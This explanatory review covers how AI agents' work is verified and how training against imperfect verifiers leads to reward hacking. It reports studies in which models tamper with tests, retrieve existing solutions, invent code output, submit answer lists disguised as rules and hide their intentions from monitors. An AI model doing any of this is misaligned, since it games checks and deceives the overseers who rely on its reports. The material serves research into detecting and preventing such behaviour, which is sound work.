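Kirgis and colleagues instead kept the task open. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that no agent could have seen the answers, and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how the personalities that a language model can adopt are structured and controlled. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a certain kind of model can handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. Researchers who had written the original papers then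 graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1. Yet most of what a program could check was in order. The agents had run hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and provided code that reproduced every result in their papers. The researchers read the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. The objections concerned what the results meant and why the agents had chosen these experiments:

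| The authors' objection | What a mechanical check would find |
|---|---|
| The agent tested a few signals inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal exists | Each test ran and gave the reported result |
| The agent hand-picked the personality traits it studied, with no principle behind the choice | The data loaded and the experiments finished |
| One measure may be circular, so that it partly assumes what it claims to show | The program calculated the measure as defined |
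| One paper added little to published work | The code and the text were new |

A mechanical check would have rejected both papers because they ran onto a tenth page and the conference allows nine. An agent could fix the length in minutes and still have no answer to the research question.

The reviewers might have been unfair. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions themselves, so they could have marked down a different but valid approach. The study's leaders also acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. They objected to what came afterwards, such as hasty generalisation, which is a fault under any approach. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different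 agent software, had most of the same weaknesses. The study covered only two questions, so it provides little evidence of how often agents would fail in this way.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which noticed many of the same faults. One objected that six failed statistics don't prove that no statistic would work. However, the reviewers listed such fatal problems among many small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. The reviewer built into the agents' own software never recommended acceptance, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record. Both papers were bad, so the experiment couldn't measure how often this reviewer would reject good work.

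Ordinary peer review would be a less demanding but noisier verifier. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An AI developer could also submit many papers and announce only those accepted.

### Checking claims against evidence

Expert reviewers are scarce, and these two papers took them days. Part of their work, though, is comparing individual claims with the sources, which an agent can do. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, tested this on reports, spreadsheets and other office work. Their verifier has no reference answer or rubric and uses the same language model as the agents it checks. It starts from ten attempts at the same task and investigates in four steps:

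1. One copy of the model finds claims on which the attempts differ and looks in the source files for evidence that settles them.
2. A second copy takes claims on which all the attempts agree and tries to prove them wrong. It also looks for requirements that every attempt overlooked.
3. A third copy reviews both sets of findings and picks the attempt with the fewest serious faults.
4. The verifier corrects that attempt where the evidence supports a change, and records what it couldn't settle.

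In the researchers' example, three attempts report a company's revenue, two as 100 million dollars and one as 120 million dollars. The first copy finds that the lower figure comes from a draft that a final report has replaced. The second finds that the revenue is in euros, though all three attempts reported dollars. A majority vote would have chosen 100 million dollars, which is wrong in both amount and currency.

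Such errors were common. In one set of tasks, 34% of the values that all ten attempts agreed on were wrong. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most frequent answer was right only 47% of the time. The table gives average scores over five benchmarks.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote over ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
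| Same files and tools, with revision but without the VeriHarness procedure | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness, choosing one of the ten | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| The best of the ten, chosen with the benchmark's own grader | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Zhang and colleagues use the unrounded scores to calculate gains over a single attempt of 6.2 points for Gemini and 6.4 for Claude. About half of that gain comes from giving a verifier the files and letting it revise, and the rest from the procedure and a set of written instructions on what to check. The last row shows that the ten attempts often include a much better one than VeriHarness picks. The method is also expensive because it requires ten attempts at a long task before the checking begins. It produces a corrected result instead of a score for each attempt, so it can't yet supply a training reward.

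The benchmarks measured these gains with their own reference answers and rubrics, so somebody already knew how to grade the tasks. Open research includes questions that no source file settles. If ten agents disagree about whether trading volume rose and the evidence supports both answers, the right response is to report both measures. VeriHarness presents both readings of an unsettled claim where the format permits. But it has no way to decide whether six failed experiments justify a general conclusion, unless one of its instructions covers that kind of overgeneralization.

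The method is still weak when the attempts agree. On tasks where all ten attempts gave the same answer, choosing among them raised the score by only 0.6 points, compared with 6.1 points where they differed. The copy that challenges shared claims never overturned a correct claim, but it missed many wrong ones. In about 70% of those misses, it confirmed an earlier step in the calculation and stopped before reaching the step with the error. When the model wrote new checking instructions based on its past failures, it added a warning against treating a recalculation as confirmation just because it matches the other attempts.

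## What happens when agents are trained against these checks

When a ledger passes the verifier, the chance that it is sound depends on how accurate the verifier is and how often the agent writes sound ledgers. If sound ledgers are rare enough, even a verifier that catches 99% of the bad ones will pass more bad ledgers than good ones. Training also makes the agent produce more of whatever passes, including bad work that first passed by accident.

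### How far to trust an acceptance

The pass rate is *v*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *v*)*w*, where *v* is the valid share of attempts, and *m* and *w* are the rates of false rejection and false acceptance. The first term counts valid passes and the second counts invalid ones, so the chance that an accepted attempt is valid is

*v*(1 − *m*) / [*v*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *v*)*w*].

If the verifier never rejects valid work, *m* is 0 and the formula simplifies to *v* / [*v* + (1 − *v*)*w*]. The table applies this simpler formula to 10,000 attempts.

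| Valid share of attempts | Valid attempts accepted | Invalid attempts accepted if *w* = 1% | Valid share of accepted attempts | The same share if *w* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 70 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 10 | About 100 | 9% | 50% |

The verifier is equally accurate in all three rows, but a solution it accepts is less likely to be correct when the task is harder. Long tasks can easily be as hard as the one in the second row. An agent with an 80% chance of getting each of 20 stages right gets all 20 right in about 1.2% of attempts.

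To keep at least 90% of accepted attempts valid, *w* must be no more than about a ninth of *v*. If one attempt in 1,000 is valid, *w* can be at most 0.011%. To show this with 95% confidence, the verifier would have to reject every one of about 27,000 independent invalid attempts, which is more eight-hour attempts than anyone is likely to collect.

Rerunning the agent until an attempt passes doesn't help either. More attempts make a pass more likely, but the first attempt to pass has the same probability of being valid as any other accepted attempt. False rejections lower that probability. If *v* and *w* are both 1% and the verifier also rejects half of all valid attempts, only 34% of accepted attempts are valid.

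The error rates can themselves rise. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a language model that judged answers without a reference answer. The share of wrong answers it accepted, *w*, was 32% when they came from a weak model and 83% when they came from a stronger one. It also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

### How training changes the error rates

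Suppose that before training, 1% of a model's ledgers are valid and another 1% are invalid but pass, perhaps because they handle the requests the verifier usually sends as special cases. The rate *w* is about 1%. If training makes both kinds more common by the same factor until 90% of attempts pass, 45% of attempts are valid, 45% are invalid but pass, and 10% fail. The verifier now passes 45 of every 55 invalid attempts, so *w* is 82%, even though the verifier is the same.

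In this example, half of the accepted attempts are valid, both before and after training. That share would fall if invalid methods were easier to learn than valid ones. Some shortcuts plausibly are easier, because a trick such as editing the test files may work on every task, while learning to write a sound ledger does little to help a model write a compiler.

False rejections tend to change in the opposite direction. Suppose half of the valid ledgers a model writes store their data in a plain log file, and the verifier rejects all of these. Training makes such ledgers rarer until the model stops writing them, so the measured rate *m* falls from 50% to zero. The verifier would still reject every log-based design, but testing it on the model's attempts no longer shows this.

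Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) observed these effects under controlled conditions in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always tell whether an answer is right, and deliberately added errors to the verifier.

| Error added to the verifier | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| It rejects correct answers written in a common mathematical notation | The model dropped the notation, then learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier |
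| It accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Accuracy stopped improving early |
| It accepts any answer containing the word "Certainly" | Accuracy stopped improving early |
| It accepts any answer containing the word "python" | Accuracy fell to nearly zero |

When the verifier accepted near misses, its false acceptance rate approached 100% by about the 50th training step. Almost every attempt then received the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from.

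The two keywords affected accuracy differently because they led to different habits. A model that learned to begin with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, but one that learned to mention Python wrote code it could not run and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi quote final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "Python", compared with 85.6% with a perfect verifier.

The error rate was low at the start because the model rarely used the word "python" before training, but the model still learned to exploit the error. Whether it learned to use a keyword depended on how often it produced the keyword by chance and how much extra reward it then earned. It never learned to use a keyword that the verifier rewarded only half the time.

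### Which error does more harm

Suppose a fraction *v* of attempts are valid, and a verifier rejects a fraction *m* of the valid attempts and accepts a fraction *w* of the invalid ones. In 10,000 attempts, it makes 10,000 × *vm* false rejections and 10,000 × (1 − *v*)*w* false acceptances. If both error rates are 10% and only 1% of attempts are valid, that is 10 false rejections and 990 false acceptances. If 90% of attempts are valid, it is 900 false rejections and 100 false acceptances. False acceptances are therefore the more common error on hard tasks and early in training, when few attempts are valid.

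False acceptances also seem to do more harm than false rejections when the errors are random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that a model learns if valid attempts pass more often than invalid ones, and gets worse if they pass less often. Experiments with Python problems matched this prediction. The difference between the two pass rates is *J* = 1 − *m* − *w*, where *m* is the share of valid attempts rejected and *w* is the share of invalid attempts accepted. But Gupta and Joshi report that even with *J* fixed at 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. With no errors, it scored 20.8.

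The difference between false rejections and false acceptances is larger when the errors follow a pattern. A model can usually get around a false rejection by finding another valid solution, as Egashira's models did when they changed their notation. These workarounds narrow the range of solutions and can be absurd. When the verifier rejected correct answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese. But if a model can trigger a false acceptance at will, it has no incentive to find a valid solution.

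Some false acceptances are harder to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two versions of a small model on 250 short Python problems. One earned its reward from the original tests, about three per problem, and the other from a separate set of about 100 per problem. Zhang registered the main predictions and tests in advance and repeated the experiment with two other models.

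The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, and about half of the programs they seemed to reward wrongly were wrong. On new problems, the two versions differed by only 0.2 points, and Zhang could rule out a difference of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, which varied from problem to problem, so the model had no general trick to learn.

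This is good evidence that weak tests don't always corrupt a model. But the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps on problems that take a few lines of code. An agent that can use a whole computer has many more general tricks available. Desai and colleagues found submissions built to get past the verifier in 10.2% of their attempts.

False rejections matter more when valid attempts are scarce. If only one attempt in a thousand produces a sound ledger, and a check rejects it because its design is unexpected, the model loses its only useful example. False rejections also matter when a customer wants variety, or when the rejected design is the best one.

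One remedy that adds little training time is to send rejected attempts to a second verifier, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Gupta and Joshi describe one such system in mathematics that raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. But the second verifier can only add results to the accepted set, so it may also accept some wrong ones, and the system's developers didn't report how many.

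### Verifiers that have to keep up

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) describes three qualities of a good verifier. A scalable verifier can feasibly score the huge number of attempts that training requires. A faithful verifier checks what the user really wants. A robust verifier still gives correct verdicts when a model is trained to score well on it.

The team argues that most verifiers have only two of these qualities. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of what users want. Language models can judge more of it at scale, but a stronger model learns to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there aren't enough of them. The team tried four kinds of verifier:

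| Task | Verifier | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | Tests, with a monitor that checks the agent's actions | Far fewer passes through shortcuts |
| Building web pages | A program operates the page in a browser, and a language model judges the recording | Better pages than with judges that saw only code and screenshots |
| Helping software engineers | The engineers' own reactions during the conversation | 28.1% success on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8% after imitating all responses alike |
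| Writing a whole project | An agent that writes and runs its own tests | A score of 23.5 after training on the attempts it approved, compared with 21.6 for random attempts |

In the web page experiment, using judges that saw only code and screenshots also led to reward hacking. The model learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its scores.

The software repair experiment gives the clearest picture of training against an imperfect verifier. The team had removed later fixes from the projects' histories and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it, but agents still found shortcuts. In one set of training runs, 4.3% of attempts retrieved material from an existing solution, and 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. Attempts that tampered with tests passed less often than average, so the protection against tampering apparently worked.

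The team then trained one version of Qwen-Turbo on test results alone and another with the monitor. The monitor lowered the reward when an agent did something suspicious, such as searching for the original fix. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent read a sample of attempts and added any new tricks to the monitor's list. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
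|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without triggering the monitor | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The ordinary pass rate fell by almost eight points, so an evaluator who looked only at that number would have chosen the model that cheated more. During the unmonitored training, the pass rate could also stay high while the share of clean passes dropped sharply.

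These results are weaker because the same monitor was used to train the second model and then to measure its honesty. A shortcut missing from the monitor's list would count as a clean pass, and training would have rewarded the second model for using one. A better test would block every known shortcut and measure how many tasks each model could still solve.

The project-writing experiment shows that false rejections do more harm when attempts are scarce. Training on 9,139 approved attempts worked better than training on the same number of random ones. But training for longer on all 19,050 attempts, good and bad, gave a score of 24.8, slightly higher than training on the approved attempts alone. The Qwen Team therefore recommends a strict verifier when attempts are plentiful and a more lenient one when they are scarce. In reinforcement learning, it matters most that the verifier ranks attempts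 correctly, because the model learns nothing when every attempt gets the same low score.

The team's experiments show that several particular verifiers did not stay effective as models improved, but they don't establish its broader conclusion that no fixed verifier can. Programs that check mathematical proofs may be an exception. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) used a proof checker as the reward and raised success on unseen problems in the benchmark DafnyBench from 66.1% to 93.5%, but it also included a separate integrity audit that could overrule the checker.

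### Passing without learning the rule

An agent can also exploit a verifier without breaking any rule or changing a test. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule for telling them apart. For example, the eastbound trains might all carry a red car. The verifier applied the model's rule to the same trains and checked whether it predicted their directions correctly.

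Some models submitted a list instead of a rule, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east". The list passes because it gives the right direction for every train in the task, but it doesn't give the direction of any other train. Other models disguised the list as a rule by writing that a train goes east if it has car 0_1, or car 1_1, and so on.

The researchers exposed these answers by renaming the trains and cars. Let *T* be the original problem and *T*′ a copy with every name replaced, so that train 0 becomes *t*1 but its car is still red. An answer is a shortcut if it is correct on *T* and wrong on *T*′. A rule about red cars passes on both problems, but a list of the old names fails on *T*′. This test is a metamorphic relation, like those for routes and search trees, and it accepts every general rule, however it is worded.

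On 1,000 problems, GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at the highest, mostly on the harder problems. The smaller GPT-5 nano took shortcuts on 184 of the 250 hardest problems, while the full GPT-5 did so on only one. The models not trained by reinforcement learning with such verifiers took none.

Helff and colleagues conclude that this kind of training causes the behaviour, but their comparison between models is weak evidence for that. They had to guess how OpenAI trained GPT-5, and two OLMo-3 models that did have this training took no shortcuts. A later version, OLMo-3.1, had more of the training and took 13 shortcuts.

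Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model the same way, except that they rewarded one on the original problems and the other on renamed ones. The first copy's scores on original and renamed problems rose together until about step 250. After that, its score on the original problems kept rising while its score on the renamed ones stalled, and by step 500 the two scores were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. The second copy's two scores stayed close throughout.

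For the ledger, a similar test would change the account identifiers, amounts and clients. A service with memorised replies would fail. But renaming exposes only shortcuts that depend on names. Suppose a model's rule is that trains with a red car or exactly three wheels go east, and this happens to fit all the examples. The rule would still fit after renaming, and only new trains could show that it is wrong.

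### Held-out properties and fresh inputs

One defence is to leave some properties out of the reward and use them only to measure the model. Hiding a test from the agent during the task is not enough, because a test that contributes to the reward still shapes the model. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a model can find a verifier's weaknesses through repeated rewards, without seeing its code.

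If the pass rate on the rewarded properties rises from 40% to 90% while the rate on the held-out ones stays at 40%, the reward has stopped measuring the quality of the work. Zhao and colleagues measured a similar gap between visible and hidden tests. But the model learns nothing from a held-out property. If the author holds out every test that involves a crash, training doesn't reward the model for writing ledgers that survive one. It is usually better to reward the simple crash tests and hold out combinations, such as a crash between two copies of the same request.

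Another defence is to generate new inputs for each run, so that an agent can't prepare a table of answers in advance. New inputs also eventually reveal a fault that a fixed set would miss and reward every time. Whoever writes the check needs a generator and a way to judge the agent's outputs on new inputs, such as properties the outputs must satisfy or an older program to compare them with.

Fresh inputs also make the reward partly random. If a fault shows on 1 input in 1,000 and the verifier tries 1,000 inputs, a faulty ledger passes 37% of the time. Two identical copies tested on different inputs would get different rewards nearly half the time. Training methods that compare several attempts at one task would then treat this random difference as a difference in quality. The verifier can avoid this by testing all the attempts in a group on the same fresh inputs and changing the inputs for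 the next group.

### Requiring every check to pass

The ledger that refuses every transfer satisfies four of the five properties, so it gets a reward of 0.8 if the reward is their average. If the verifier requires all five, the reward is 0, and an agent gains nothing by satisfying the easy properties and ignoring the hard one.

The verifier must also confirm that every check ran. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep extending their own programs, a step earns zero if the program doesn't build, if the tests take too long, or if fewer tests run than the verifier expects. Otherwise an agent could pass by preventing the difficult tests from starting.

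Requiring every check to pass leads to more false rejections and fewer rewards. If each of 50 checks independently fails a valid ledger 1% of the time, for reasons such as a slow network, only 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61%, of valid ledgers pass. The requirement also gives up the benefits of partial credit in long tasks.

Extra checks add less protection if they make the same mistakes. Suppose nine language models each accept 20% of invalid work. If their errors were independent, all nine would accept about one invalid result in two million. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine judges' errors overlapped so much that the judges together were worth about two independent votes. Two independent judges with the same 20% error rate would both accept 4% of invalid work.

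### Revising the verifier during training

Training uncovers weaknesses in the verifier that nobody predicted, so its author can look for and repair them during training. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, compared this with other responses to suspicious attempts. They used a 4-billion-parameter model and 256 software projects with known weaknesses in their verifiers. To make shortcuts likely, they first trained the model on examples that included 3,000 cases of hacking.

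| Response to a suspicious attempt | Share of training attempts that hacked | New tasks solved at least once in eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Penalise it, judging by the model's reasoning and code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Penalise it, judging by what the code does | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Stop using the task | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Ignore the attempt in training | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair the verifier | 0.06% | 46.7% |

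Penalties based on the model's reasoning failed because the model learned to disguise its intentions, and after step 67 the monitor caught fewer than 1% of the hacks. Dropping tasks failed because nearly every task had a weakness, so only 5 of the 256 remained in use. The other three methods judged attempts by what their code did, and all three almost eliminated hacking. Good evidence about the agent's actions therefore seems to matter more than the choice between penalties, omission and repair, though repair led to the best results on new tasks.

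Repairing a verifier can easily make it too strict. Lu and colleagues accept a repair only if the task stays the same, the shortcut now fails, and the reference answer and other solutions believed to be valid still pass. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the reference answer. In the same audit, running every repair before accepting it fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60.

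A verifier can also accept the reference answer and still reject other correct solutions. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a system in which one agent attacks a verifier and another repairs it. In one experiment, the repairs blocked a legitimate way of loading compiled code, and nobody noticed at first because the reference answer didn't use it. The full system therefore has a third agent solve the task again after each repair. For an eight-hour task, each repair requires another eight-hour attempt, which covers only one of the many valid designs.

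Revising the verifier also makes progress harder to measure. If the pass rate drops from 60% to 50% after a repair, the model may have become worse or the verifier may have stopped accepting bad work. To find out, the evaluator has to run the new verifier on saved attempts from earlier in training. *EvolveCoder* (2026), which repeatedly writes harder tests based on the model's solutions, also has to remove redundant tests to limit the computation needed to run them.
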